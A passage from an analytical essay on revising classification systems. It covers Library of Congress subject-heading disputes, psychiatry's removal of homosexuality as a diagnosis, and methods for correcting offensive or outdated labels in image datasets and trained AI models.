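| Lake Ontario | The president | None | 8 days |

Place names are easier to change than "Illegal aliens", because one name usually replaces another and nobody has to reread the books. That explains only some of the difference in speed, since replacing "African American History Month" with "Black History Month" is also simple. Libraries' proposal for that change appeared on the Library of Congress's *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)* (2025), and the deadline for comments was 23 March 2026. The Library had paused most work on outside proposals during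 2025 while it moved to a new catalogue system, but it worked on the Gulf of America change in March of that year.

### What counts as a neutral heading

After Congress's 2017 instruction, the Library published a new instruction sheet, H 204, on how it evaluates proposals. Under H 204, headings should reflect common usage, make books easier to find and use "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology". The Library does not define "neutral" there or anywhere else in its manual.

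Bailund and colleagues studied the Library's refusals from July 2005 to December 2024 to find out how it applies this standard. The Library had used similar reasoning long before 2017, rejecting "Water scarcity" in 2008 because "Water-supply" required no judgment about how much water there was. In 2017 it rejected "Genocide denial", saying that "Genocide" already covered both sides of the topic, although the list has a heading for "Holocaust denial literature".

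The most detailed case is the proposed heading "White flight", the movement of white residents out of areas that are becoming more racially mixed. Cataloguers supported the proposal with a book that used the term in its title and three reference works that defined it. The Library refused in 2024, saying that no existing heading combined migration with the social reason for it and that introducing one would conflict with neutrality. Other librarians replied that the heading "Amenity migration" already combined the two. A reader looking for books on white flight now has to guess which broader headings the cataloguer used.

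Bailund and colleagues conclude that the Library uses neutrality to keep criticism of racism and other prejudice out of the list. Their examples support this for particular headings, and the "White flight" decision looks inconsistent. But they examined refusals, and the Library accepts most proposals. It accepted "White privilege (Social structure)" in 2022 after refusing similar headings twice, and replaced "Slaves" with "Enslaved persons" in 2023. Researchers would have to compare acceptance rates to show that the Library treats such topics more harshly than others.

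Bailund and colleagues recommend replacing neutrality with equity, and prioritizing the words communities use for themselves over those in published books. This would settle the Denali dispute in favour of the Indigenous name. It would help less with the Gulf of Mexico, where the objection was mainly about established usage and accuracy. It also requires someone to decide who speaks for a community. They want an outside advisory group that would exclude experts who harm marginalized people, but its members could disagree about who fits that description, just as they could disagree about what is neutral.

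The Library has often relied on official wording. It cited legal terminology when it refused the Dartmouth students' request in 2014, and it cited a federal board when it changed the heading for the gulf. This standard is easy to apply and protects the Library from some accusations of taking sides. But politicians can change the official wording, and the headings then change for reasons unrelated to books or readers.

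### Who can disagree

Comments sometimes defeat a proposal. In late 2024, a tentative list included a proposal to rename "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" as "Gender-critical feminism". According to *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action*, librarians circulated an open letter and a ten-page rebuttal that compared how often publications used each term. More than 300 people wrote to the Library, which rejected the proposal in January 2025 and cited the number of emails among its reasons. The evidence about usage was a better reason than the number of emails, since an organized campaign for the opposite result could also produce hundreds.

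The Library has also narrowed the opportunities to take part. In June 2024 it changed its open editorial meetings from monthly to quarterly, despite a protest letter with 211 signatures. It capped attendance at the January 2025 meeting at 75 but lifted the cap after complaints. It now plans a discussion group on modernizing the headings, to begin in January 2027. In *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress*, Shaw (2026) asked colleagues to support a request for details about the group, including who its members would be.

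A library that disagrees with a Library of Congress heading can still use its own. In 2025, the National Library of New Zealand decided to create local records for Denali and the Gulf of Mexico. Canada went further after the Lake Ontario heading changed, because it already maintained a national list, Canadian Subject Headings, that other libraries could use. On 25 September 2026, two weeks after the Library of Congress approved "Lake America", Library and Archives Canada announced that it had added "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" to that list. In its notice, reproduced in Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake"* (2026), the institution explained that the lake is largely in Canada and that libraries should be able to use its Canadian name. It also told its staff to stop assigning the American heading.

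Canadian libraries can download the heading for free, so they don't each have to create and maintain their own. But the same lake now has different official headings on each side of the border, and libraries that exchange records across it have to convert one heading into the other or keep both. Small libraries elsewhere may be unable to choose a heading. The ALA committee warned in 2025 that many lack the staff or software to make local changes, so they will use whatever heading arrives with the next update.

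## Removing a diagnosis: homosexuality in psychiatric and library classification

The Library of Congress once took its categories for books about sexuality from psychiatry. Its 1910 shelving scheme put homosexuality under "Abnormal sex relations", together with sadism, fetishism and prostitution. The entry for general works mentioned *Psychopathia Sexualis*, psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing's 1886 study of sexual "perversions". Adler (2015) concludes in *Let's Not Homosexualize the Library Stacks* that this book seems to have been the basis for the whole class.

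Krafft-Ebing thought homosexuality was a congenital, degenerative disease. Psychiatrists later gave up that theory, and Sigmund Freud denied that homosexuality was an illness. The American Psychiatric Association nevertheless listed it as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM, in 1952, and as a "sexual deviation" in the second edition in 1968. By then the diagnosis rested on a different theory. According to *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015), American psychiatrists had come under the influence of psychoanalysts who believed that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that inadequate parenting made some people avoid the other sex.

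### Evelyn Hooker's matched pairs

Psychiatrists based their view of homosexuality mostly on gay men who had come for treatment or were in prison. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker recruited 30 gay men from outside both groups with the help of the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation. She matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, education and IQ. All 60 took the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Clinicians at the time used it to diagnose homosexuality.

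For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, Hooker (1957) had two Rorschach experts rate each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted) without knowing which men were gay. One expert rated 22 of the gay men and 23 of the heterosexual men as average or better. The other gave those ratings to 22 gay men and 19 heterosexual men. Hooker then showed them the records in matched pairs and asked which man was gay. One expert answered correctly for 17 of the 30 pairs and the other for 18, while guessing would get about 15.

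The study could not show how common mental illness was among gay men. Hooker said neither group was a random sample, and she had excluded anyone in therapy and five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed. The experts agreed on the ratings of only 19 of the 60 men. But a few well-adjusted gay men are enough to refute the prevailing opinion of the time that homosexuality in an adult was always a symptom of a severe emotional disorder. Hooker "very tentatively" suggested that homosexuality did not exist "as a clinical entity".

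Other research supported the same conclusion, though less directly. Alfred Kinsey's surveys found homosexual activity in 37 percent of men, but a common condition can still be an illness. *Beyond the Depathologization of Homosexuality* (Molldrem, 2021) shows that Hooker always held that homosexuality was not an illness but changed her mind several times about what caused it.

### Protests and a new definition of disorder

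Psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until gay activists disrupted the association's annual meeting in 1970. The psychiatrist Kent Robinson then warned the programme chairman that the activists might disrupt the entire 1971 meeting unless they got their own panel, and the chairman quickly agreed to one (Bayer, 1987, *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry*). Its speakers included the activists Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings, who explained how the diagnosis stigmatized gay people. In 1972, Kameny and Gittings returned with John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he could have lost his career.

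Robert Spitzer, who served on the committee responsible for the categories in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, wrote the proposal that the association eventually adopted. In his paper, part of the association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), he set aside the causes of homosexuality and argued that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or is regularly associated with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not meet this definition.

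Spitzer argued against treating a failure to function heterosexually as an impairment in itself. If falling short of an ideal were enough for a diagnosis, he said, the manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism, racism and religious fanaticism. He did not claim that homosexuality was "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality, which allowed psychiatrists who disagreed about that to support the same change. He also wanted to remove an excuse for denying gay people their civil rights.

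Spitzer's definition was reasonable, but its weak point was that he had devised it during a dispute over one diagnosis. The association also did not apply it evenly. Spitzer conceded that mild voyeurism might not meet the definition either, but the association kept voyeurism in the manual.

On 15 December 1973, 13 trustees voted for the change, two abstained and four were absent, according to Time's *The Sexes*. Accounts differ on how the proposal reached the trustees. Drescher writes that the committee responsible for the categories agreed with it. In *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, Zachar and Kendler (2012) say that Spitzer expected that committee to refuse, so he bypassed it and won the support of three other committees.

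### The opponents' case and the 1974 vote

The psychoanalysts Charles Socarides and Irving Bieber led the opposition. They relied on clinical experience, including Bieber's survey of 77 psychiatrists, which EBSCO dates to the late 1950s. They believed that homosexuality was a disturbance of sexual development and that deleting the diagnosis would discourage people from seeking treatment they needed. Socarides told Time that billions of years of evolution showed that male and female were "programmed to mate with the opposite sex". The opponents also complained that the committee had no specialists in homosexuality and that the association was giving in to a small, vocal group of activists.

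Critics of the removal were right about the pressure, since the activists had won their first panel with a threat. The threat explains why psychiatrists listened, but it doesn't show whether the activists were right. The argument from evolution would also make celibacy a disorder. The complaint about specialists is harder to dismiss, although Zachar and Kendler point out that many specialists had an interest in keeping the category they worked on. Clinical experience was also a poor guide to gay people who never sought treatment, and Drescher says that nobody had properly verified the psychoanalysts' claims to have cured patients.

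The opponents collected 234 signatures and forced a vote of the whole membership. The APA Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum* records 5,854 votes for the trustees' decision and 3,810 against, with 367 abstentions. The usual figure of 58 percent in favour counts the abstentions; without them, the share was 61 percent. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, reported 17,910 eligible voters, which makes the turnout 56 percent, although Socarides later claimed that only a quarter of eligible members had voted.

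Socarides had a better complaint about a letter urging members to support the trustees. All three candidates for president of the association and two of its vice presidents had signed it, but the letter did not disclose that the National Gay Task Force had paid $3,000 to print and mail it. Judd Marmor, one of the signers, admitted that the group should have identified itself, though he said the letter expressed the signers' own views. The secrecy was wrong, but nobody showed that it decided the vote, since more than 1,000 supporters would have had to vote the other way to reverse the result.

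### The categories that replaced it

The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality itself as a diagnosis but kept one for gay people who were unhappy about their orientation. The World Health Organization (WHO) later did much the same in its own manual, the ICD.

| Manual | Category | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-II, 1968 | Homosexuality | Not defined |
| DSM-II, from 1974 | Sexual orientation disturbance | People attracted mainly to their own sex who were disturbed by this, in conflict with it or wished to change |
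| DSM-III, 1980 | Ego-dystonic homosexuality | People who wanted more heterosexual arousal and said their homosexual arousal was unwanted and persistently distressing |
| DSM-III-R, 1987 | None | |
| ICD-10, 1990 | Ego-dystonic sexual orientation | People who wished their orientation were different because of associated disorders |

"Sexual orientation disturbance" kept the old code number, 302.0, with "Homosexuality" in brackets after the new name. It also stayed under "Sexual deviations", a heading for people whose sexual interests were mainly in "objects other than people of the opposite sex". By that definition, every gay person still counted as a deviant. According to a footnote in the manual, the heading was inconsistent with the trustees' decision but was left unchanged "for the time being" because nobody had made a specific proposal for changing it.

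Drescher suggests that an unhappy heterosexual could in theory have received the new diagnosis, but the definition covered only people attracted to their own sex. Critics of the later version asked whether Black people unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, were mentally ill too. Spitzer's reply to his opponents had depended on treating distress as a sign of disorder. He had not addressed distress caused by other people's hostility, which the diagnosis could make worse.

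### Other manuals, other timetables

The 1973 decision applied only to the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which kept a diagnosis related to homosexuality until 1987. That year, a separate organization, the American Psychological Association (1987), noted that many American psychologists still used ICD-9-CM, the American version of the WHO's ICD-9, for insurance claims and research. ICD-9-CM still listed homosexuality.

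The WHO removed homosexuality itself as a diagnosis when it approved ICD-10 in 1990, but it introduced a version of the ego-dystonic diagnosis that American psychiatrists had already abandoned. ICD-10 also had diagnoses for people distressed by uncertainty about their orientation and for people whose orientation caused trouble with a partner. China's psychiatric manual did not drop homosexuality until 2001, according to EBSCO. WordNet had no connection to any of these revisions, and ImageNet inherited WordNet's link from "bisexual" to "sensualist" decades after 1973.

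A WHO working group reviewed whether ICD-10's remaining categories related to sexual orientation were needed. In *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, Cochran, Drescher and colleagues (2014) searched three research databases and found no publications on two of the categories. The most recent peer-reviewed mention of "ego-dystonic homosexuality" was from 1995. They also pointed out that ICD-10 did not count social conflict alone as a mental disorder, so distress caused by discrimination should never have counted as one. ICD-11, which the WHO approved in May 2019, has none of these categories.

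The WHO moved the category for transgender people instead of deleting it. According to WHO/Europe's *transgender health in the context of ICD-11*, ICD-11 replaced "transsexualism" and "gender identity disorder of children" with "gender incongruence", and moved it from the chapter on mental disorders to a new one on sexual health. The WHO, quoted in The Advocate, said it kept a code because transgender people have "significant health care needs" that are easier to meet with one. The difference makes sense because some transgender people want medical treatment, which insurers usually won't pay for without a code, while being gay needs no treatment. A code in any list of diseases may still carry some stigma, but without one, patients could have lost their care.

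### The library's correction

Gittings, who had spoken to the psychiatrists, also led the American Library Association's Task Force on Gay Liberation, which 50 librarians had started in 1970. As a young woman she had looked for books about people like herself under "Sexual perversion", and she later recalled that she "half believed" such labels. Sanford Berman, the librarian Steve Wolf and the task force all pressed the Library of Congress to change the labels.

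In February 1972 an official told Wolf that the Library's headings and classes could "never be found in the vanguard of social change". By June, about a year and a half before the psychiatrists removed the diagnosis, the Library had replaced "Sexual perversion" with "Sexual deviation", deleted the cross-references from it to "Homosexuality", and taken homosexuality out of the abnormal class in its shelving scheme.

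The Library changed the shelving scheme mainly by removing an indentation from the printed list. The class numbers stayed the same, so the books stayed in the same place. In 1989 a reader at the University of Washington complained that books on gay men and lesbians stood beside books on child molestation. The Library's Mary Pietris replied that this was "an accident of classification". Adler disagrees, arguing that the 1910 scheme put the subjects together only because it treated both as abnormal. She thinks the cost of renumbering would be prohibitive, since every library using the scheme would have to change its records and labels and move the books.

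Renaming a heading can also carry an old mistake forward. Jeannette Foster's *Sex Variant Women in Literature* (1956) is a study of love between women in books, and the Library originally gave it the heading "Sexual perversion". That heading became "Sexual deviation" and, in 2007, "Paraphilias", a psychiatric term for unusual sexual interests. Adler found that the Library's record for the earliest edition had the heading "Paraphilias in literature", while later editions had "Lesbians in literature". Each new name was more polite, but the early record still put lesbians in the wrong category, and fixing that required someone to look at the book again.

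Agreeing on a better name took even longer. In 1974 the task force resolved that "homosexual" was an inappropriate heading for gay people. The activist Jack Baker had found that only 16 of 652 gay organisations used the word in their names. In 1975 the Library endorsed a statement that headings should use the names groups prefer, but it did not adopt "Gays" until 1988. Gittings insisted that "Gays" included women, but some lesbians thought it erased them. Berman immediately petitioned for separate headings.

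### What a vote can settle

Zachar and Kendler compare the psychiatrists' vote on homosexuality with the International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote that Pluto was not a planet. The astronomers decided that a planet must have cleared other bodies from the region of its orbit, which Pluto has not done. Their vote settled what textbooks would call Pluto, but did not change its size or orbit. Similarly, the psychiatrists' vote could settle what their manual listed, but not how many gay people were distressed or why.

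Drescher stresses that members voted on whether to support the trustees, not directly on whether homosexuality was a disorder. He also notes that the people who had demanded the vote later objected that votes cannot decide science. Zachar and Kendler think a vote is defensible when the evidence does not settle the question, the decision cannot wait and the procedure is fair. Psychiatrists have less freedom to wait than astronomers deciding whether Pluto is a planet, because patients need treatment and insurers need codes. Unlike Pluto, the people psychiatrists classify are also affected by the decision.

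The change was both scientific and political. Hooker's study had been available for 13 years before the protests began, so the evidence alone had not been enough to make psychiatrists reconsider. Politics explains the timing of the association's decision better than it explains whether the decision was right. Spitzer's argument did not come from the protests and can be judged on its merits. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), he argued that the issue was a value judgment about heterosexuality. The original listing had depended on such a judgment too.

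### Proposals for the next manual

After publishing the DSM's fifth edition in 2013, the association opened an online portal where anyone can suggest adding, changing or deleting a diagnosis, so outsiders no longer have to threaten to disrupt a meeting to propose a change. In January 2026 it announced plans to make the next manual a "living document", with online updates and advice from people who have psychiatric conditions (Michigan Public, 2026). Editors could then correct a faulty parent heading without waiting for a new printing, though researchers would need to record which version they had used.

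The portal still favours researchers over patients. Oquendo (2026), in *Initial strategy for the future of DSM*, says the association expects each proposal to include a thorough, scholarly review of the literature. Researchers can write one much more easily than patients whose main evidence is how a diagnosis has affected their lives. Kameny and Gittings offered psychiatrists this kind of evidence in 1971.

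## Correcting the categories an AI system uses

Correcting a dataset has less effect than correcting an online manual, which changes for every reader at once. People download copies of datasets, and a new version on the official website does not change those copies or the models developers have already trained on them.

ImageNet's 2021 release dropped nearly all the old person categories. Luccioni and Crawford checked which version developers had used for 65 models in timm, a large library of pretrained image models.

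| Version of ImageNet | Models trained on it |
|---|---|
| Cleaned version, 2021 | 1 |
| Original full version, 2011 | 24 |
| Google's variant | 32 |
| Microsoft's variant | 6 |
| A reduced version by outside researchers | 2 |

Google's variant has two categories that the 2011 list lacks, "picture" and "bleacher". Microsoft's lists the labels in a different order and still includes the categories that ImageNet's team removed. The reduced version left out small categories, regardless of their names.

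These totals make developers look more careless than they were, because 45 of the models came out before the cleaned version. Only one of the 20 later models used it. Those 20 belong to five model families, so they reflect about five decisions, and in four of them the developers chose an uncleaned version. ImageNet's website no longer offers the 2011 version, but other sites do.

Even developers who switch to the cleaned version get some pictures from the deleted categories under other labels. Pictures once labelled "lover", for example, are now labelled "bosom".

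### Retired datasets that stay in use

Withdrawing a whole dataset does not reliably stop people from using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) tracked two collections of pictures of people, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC. Both disappeared from their official sites in April 2019 after criticism of how their creators had collected the pictures. In a 20 percent sample of the papers that cited them, the researchers found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, which suggests about 270 and 365 uses in all. Some of that work may have begun before the withdrawal, but the data were still easy to get. Twenty code repositories offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and seven datasets derived from the two collections still contained original pictures.

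Poor communication probably contributed to the continued use of withdrawn datasets. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared the retirement or partial removal of six datasets. Only the creators of Tiny Images told people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and the dataset's page gave no reason. Less than two months later, somebody uploaded a copy to a file-sharing site, where a researcher could find it without learning that anyone had objected.

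In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked whether a dataset of European Union law still contained errors that had been officially corrected. Of the 2,082 errors the search could test, 1,989 (95.5 percent) were still uncorrected. A collection of scientific papers included about 12,200 retracted ones, and for 79 percent of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The exact figures are uncertain because Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool, an AI model did nearly all the reading, and several of the study's checks failed. Still, the legal dataset apparently contained no correction notices, which makes the high share of uncorrected errors easy to believe.

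### Why nobody can edit a label inside a model

When the Library of Congress renames a heading, software can find the old heading in each catalogue record and replace it. A trained classifier also has a list of label names, which anyone with access to the program can edit. But renaming a label doesn't change what the model learned from it, most of which is in the features the model uses for all its labels.

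Those features also reflect every other picture in the training data, so nobody can find the part that came from "snob" and replace it. The table compares five ways to make a correction.

| Correction | What it changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the output list | The answers the program can give | All the features |
| Relabel the dataset | Models that developers train on it later | Existing models and old copies of the data |
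| Fine-tune the model | Whatever the new training data affect | Associations that the new data never test |
| Unlearn a category | Often mainly the final weights | Features that can still identify the category |
| Retrain from scratch | Everything the model learned from the old labels | Whatever the remaining pictures teach |

Editing the list of categories takes minutes and can have a large effect, as adding a "child" label did in OpenAI's test of CLIP. Relabelling pictures costs more. Having specialists check 13,450 ImageNet pictures of wild animals cost nearly $10,000, or about 74 cents each. At that rate, checking the 1.18 million pictures in the original person subtree would cost about $870,000. Reviewing the subtree's 2,832 category names is much cheaper but leaves mislabelled pictures in place.

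### What fine-tuning can correct

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset for a particular job. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether a bias survives fine-tuning in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They put a yellow square on some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a model, and then fine-tuned it for other tasks with pictures that had no squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused mistakes. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when they retrained the whole network instead of only the last layer.

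Their explanation uses a simple classifier with two possible answers. For one training picture, the adjustment to the weights is proportional to

$$(\sigma(w^\top x) - y)\,x$$

where *x* is the picture's features, *w* is the weights, *y* is the correct answer (0 or 1) and σ(*w*ᵀ*x*) is the probability the model gives to answer 1. The first part of the formula is the model's error, which the formula multiplies by the features. If one feature measures yellow squares and is zero in every new picture, the adjustment to its weight is always zero. The model keeps whatever it learned about yellow squares, however long the fine-tuning lasts.

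When Salman and colleagues added squares evenly across the categories in the new dataset, retraining the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer left some of it. They found the same weakness with a more natural bias. They trained a model on faces in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women, then retrained its last layer on faces balanced by age and gender. The model was still more likely to label men "old".

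Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one model to sort faces by gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 new attributes, and compared how often the models wrongly assigned an attribute to women and to men. The gender-trained model was no more biased than the others for seven attributes, but it was more biased for the other four, including blond hair and bags under the eyes. With about 4,096 pictures, the difference disappeared even for bags under the eyes, where it had been largest.

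Developers can also choose the fine-tuning pictures to counteract a bias. In one test, Wang and Russakovsky increased the share of women among the pictures with an attribute from 20 to 30 percent. This cut the bias almost in half without making the model less accurate.

Differences in method explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. Fine-tuning can correct an association if it changes the whole network and the new pictures contradict the association. Fine-tuning a model on photographs of office workers in suits is therefore unlikely to correct what the model learned about people in traditional dress.

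Researchers disagree about when to intervene against bias in language models. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) found that changing the pretrained model before fine-tuning hardly reduced bias in the resulting classifiers, while small changes to the fine-tuning data had a significant effect. But the review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reducing bias in the pretrained model does help the models built from it. It also notes that most research on this kind of transfer concerns language, so few studies cover images.

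### Deleting a category from a trained model

"Unlearning" methods try to remove a category from a trained model without training a new one. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that the methods it tested mainly changed the final weights. The models seemed to have forgotten the category, but a simple new classifier trained on their features could still recognise it.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that training can hide information without removing it, using a tiny network that compresses 16 inputs into four numbers. They trained the network to stop reporting one input, then restored a single number to its earlier value. The network's ability to tell whether the input was present rose from 0.505 to 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they let the training change the network's internal features as well, the score after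 restoring that number was only 0.501. Training that changes internal features can therefore weaken information that a shallower change only hides, though more flexible tests still found traces of it.

Even after full retraining without a category, a model may still be able to recognise it. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) examined models trained without any pictures of certain categories. A simple classifier trained on these models' features could still recognise the missing categories, and did so better when the original model was more accurate. Features that describe pictures well in general also describe pictures from categories the model never saw. This fits the earlier finding that a network trained on broad labels could still tell macaques from other monkeys.

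A model retrained without "snob" may still group similar pictures together. For an insult, this matters less than it may seem, because the model has not learned to attach the word to those pictures and someone would have to add the label again. Cai and colleagues also offer a method that moves an unwanted category's features onto those of other categories. New classifiers rarely recognised the unwanted category afterwards.

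The replacement for a deleted category also affects the result. *UnHype* (2026) removed concepts such as "golf ball" from an image generator. When it redirected "golf ball" to "a sports ball", the generator still drew related objects well. When it redirected removed concepts to an empty phrase, the generator also got worse at drawing related concepts. A library's cross-reference helps in a similar way to the first approach, by directing readers who look up an old term to its replacement.

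Regulators can demand the most thorough correction. In a settlement described by Luccioni and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Ever to delete certain users' photographs and the models it had built with them. Most companies won't retrain a large model just to remove some bad labels, but they train new models regularly, and correcting the data before a planned training run adds little to its cost. Until then, they can edit the list of labels the current model can output and fine-tune the whole network.

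### Four rival remedies

Luccioni and Crawford want dataset builders to stop assigning categories to people from their pictures. They ask why someone hanging up laundry should be labeled a "washerwoman", or someone playing a piano a "rockstar". If a label depends on facts outside the picture, more careful annotators cannot make it reliable. The people in ImageNet also never agreed to be included. Banning this practice would have prevented every insult in ImageNet Roulette, without anyone having to decide which of 2,832 categories were acceptable.

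One objection to Luccioni and Crawford's proposal is that audits such as *Gender Shades* need labels to show who is getting worse results. They partly answer it by praising the Casual Conversations dataset, whose participants gave consent, were paid and stated their own age and gender. Their proposal therefore rules out guesses by strangers but still allows audits that use people's own answers. It would be a loss for blind users who want a description of a photograph. It also cannot remove categories from models like CLIP, because users supply those themselves. A ban would have to apply to users too, as the European Union's does.

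Supporters of filtering and repair can reply that most of a dataset is worth saving. ImageNet's team could remove most of the person categories and keep the dogs and sailboats. Withdrawing Tiny Images removed harmless categories along with the slurs. But Birhane, who advocated deleting that dataset's offensive categories, considered the lack of consent the main problem, and no change to the labels can fix that. Repairs also tend to change only the names of categories, as when the Library of Congress made an offensive heading more polite but left it assigned to the wrong book.

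Another possibility is to keep several schemes and state whose view each one represents, as Feinberg recommends. Libraries already do this with Dewey's two arrangements of religion, so a Korean public library and a Christian theological library can each use the one that suits its needs. This is technically easy with models that accept categories or a written policy at the time of use. But most people use the default, so the choice of default still matters. The versions also need to be clearly declared, which has not happened with ImageNet, where several lists circulate under one name. A difference of viewpoint is a poor reason to preserve a list that classifies people as "bad person".

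The last remedy is to let people maintain the categories that describe them. The Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms that grew out of a thesaurus at the Dutch archive IHLIA, has its own editorial board, and libraries can use its terms alongside Library of Congress headings. According to Librarianship.ca, the Saskatchewan Indigenous Subject Headings project in Canada asked Indigenous groups which terms they preferred and turned these into headings for the province's libraries. The history of cataloguing and psychiatry supports this approach, since a student at Dartmouth and activists such as Barbara Gittings objected to categories that professionals had accepted for decades.

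Groups can disagree, however, as gay men and lesbians did about the heading "Gays", and the work needs people with time to do it. Some categories also have no organised group behind them. People with a first conviction could reasonably claim a say over "first offender", but no group represents people labelled "snobs". Using a community's vocabulary also doesn't make a guess accurate. A term from the Homosaurus may suit a book whose subject is clear, but it would be as unreliable as any other label when applied to a stranger's face.

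The remedy depends on what is wrong with a category. Developers should not assign a label that a picture cannot support, no matter who chose the word. They can repair a list that is mostly sound but contains duplicates, slurs or false links. Affected groups have the best claim to name identities, and parallel schemes make sense when users' purposes really differ, as those of two libraries might. Each remedy also requires a procedure for passing the decision on to the people who use the list.

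### A revision procedure

The failures in these cases suggest seven parts for such a procedure.

| Part | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public proposals | ImageNet's insults stayed in the dataset for about a decade | Staff time, and organised campaigns |
| Stated criteria | The Library of Congress did not define "neutral" | Rules that fit unusual cases badly |
| Comment before a decision | Libraries had one day to comment on "Gulf of America" | Delay, which a determined opponent can prolong |
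| Record of old terms | The licence and explanation for MS-Celeb-1M disappeared | Insults remain available |
| Map between versions | Companies train on differing lists called ImageNet | Skilled work at every revision |
| Notice to users | Researchers kept using retired datasets | Someone must keep track of users |
| Right to diverge | Canadian libraries received the heading "Lake America" | Conversion between lists |

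San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose criteria for retiring the tests that developers use to compare models. Several of these criteria, including a high rate of wrong labels, outdated assumptions and words whose meaning has changed, would also suit a label list. They treat the criteria as flexible guidance, like legal precedents, and recommend correcting only the faulty part of a test when the rest is sound. They also want a named contact, a timetable for appeals and a board of independent experts.

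The proposal would let government agencies or industry panels retire a test that its creators have abandoned. This is reasonable because companies have little incentive to drop a test that makes their models look good. But the Lake Ontario case shows that a government can also change a category for reasons unrelated to the people who use it. Appeals and published reasons are therefore important. They would slow the process, so a maintainer should be able to suspend an obvious slur at once and hear objections afterwards.

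People who maintain scientific vocabularies already have a workable method for handling old terms. They mark a term "obsolete", keep its permanent identifier and add a pointer to its replacement, as *10 Simple Rules for Improving Your Standardized Fields and Terms* (2025) explains. A database that still uses the old term can then update automatically. For offensive material, Luccioni and colleagues suggest restricting access to researchers and others with a legitimate need. This keeps the material available for checking later what a model learned from.

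A map between old and new labels helps keep scores comparable, but it works better when categories are merged than when they are split. Suppose a test has 50 pictures of a "professor" and 50 of an "assistant professor", and a model confuses the two in 30 of the 100. If an editor merges the categories, those 30 answers become correct and the model's score rises, although the model has not changed. A program can recalculate the old results because each old label has one new equivalent. If an editor splits a category, someone has to look at each picture in it again to decide where it belongs.

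Researchers can also run an old model on the new test, if they still have the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found 1,348 papers whose closed models from major providers had all been shut down by June 2026. Nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. Changing the categories permanently prevents comparisons with such models unless someone saved their individual answers. This is a good reason to publish answers as well as scores, and to report new models under both the old and new categories for a while, but it does little to justify keeping a category that everyone agrees is wrong.

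Dataset creators have difficulty notifying users because they often do not know who has their data. Peng and colleagues found that none of 38 datasets had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 papers listed where to get the data they used. Luccioni and colleagues propose identifiers, a central register of retired datasets, and a requirement that authors confirm to conferences that they have not used a retired dataset. A company may hesitate to publish its reasons for retiring a dataset if they could amount to an admission of legal liability.

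A correction notice should state the date of each version and which one replaces the other. Gracia showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages. Without dates or labels, the models chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing. With a date and a label on each version, the four larger models chose the corrected one at least 99 percent of the time. The test put the labels in the question, so it does not show that they would work as well in training data. Labels would at least let a developer's software find and remove the old version.

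Anyone should be free to change a shared list of categories, but they should give the new list its own name and publish a mapping from its categories to the original ones. Canada's library published its own heading for Lake Ontario and told other libraries how to get it. Google and Microsoft also diverged from ImageNet, but someone comparing models can easily miss the difference.

### Current practice

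Some maintainers of open data already follow parts of this procedure. Open English Wordnet takes proposals on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public can see the discussion and every change to the files, and it publishes numbered yearly editions. It also links its synsets to a shared index that gives each concept a permanent number across wordnets in different languages. ImageNet's category numbers, however, come from an old Princeton version of WordNet, in which a synset's number was its position in a file. ImageNet did not change when Open English Wordnet removed gendered language in 2024. To update ImageNet, someone would have to map the new entries to the old numbers and then decide which changes to adopt.

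Wikidata keeps a public history of every edit. Each item has a permanent number, and when editors merge two items, the old number redirects to the remaining one. Editors can also mark a statement as deprecated and give a reason, instead of deleting it. They discuss new kinds of relation before creating them, but anyone can usually change a link between two existing categories immediately, and objections come afterwards. This lets editors correct mistakes quickly, but it also lets new ones in. A copy of the hierarchy, like the one SAM 3's developers made, does not include later corrections or mistakes.

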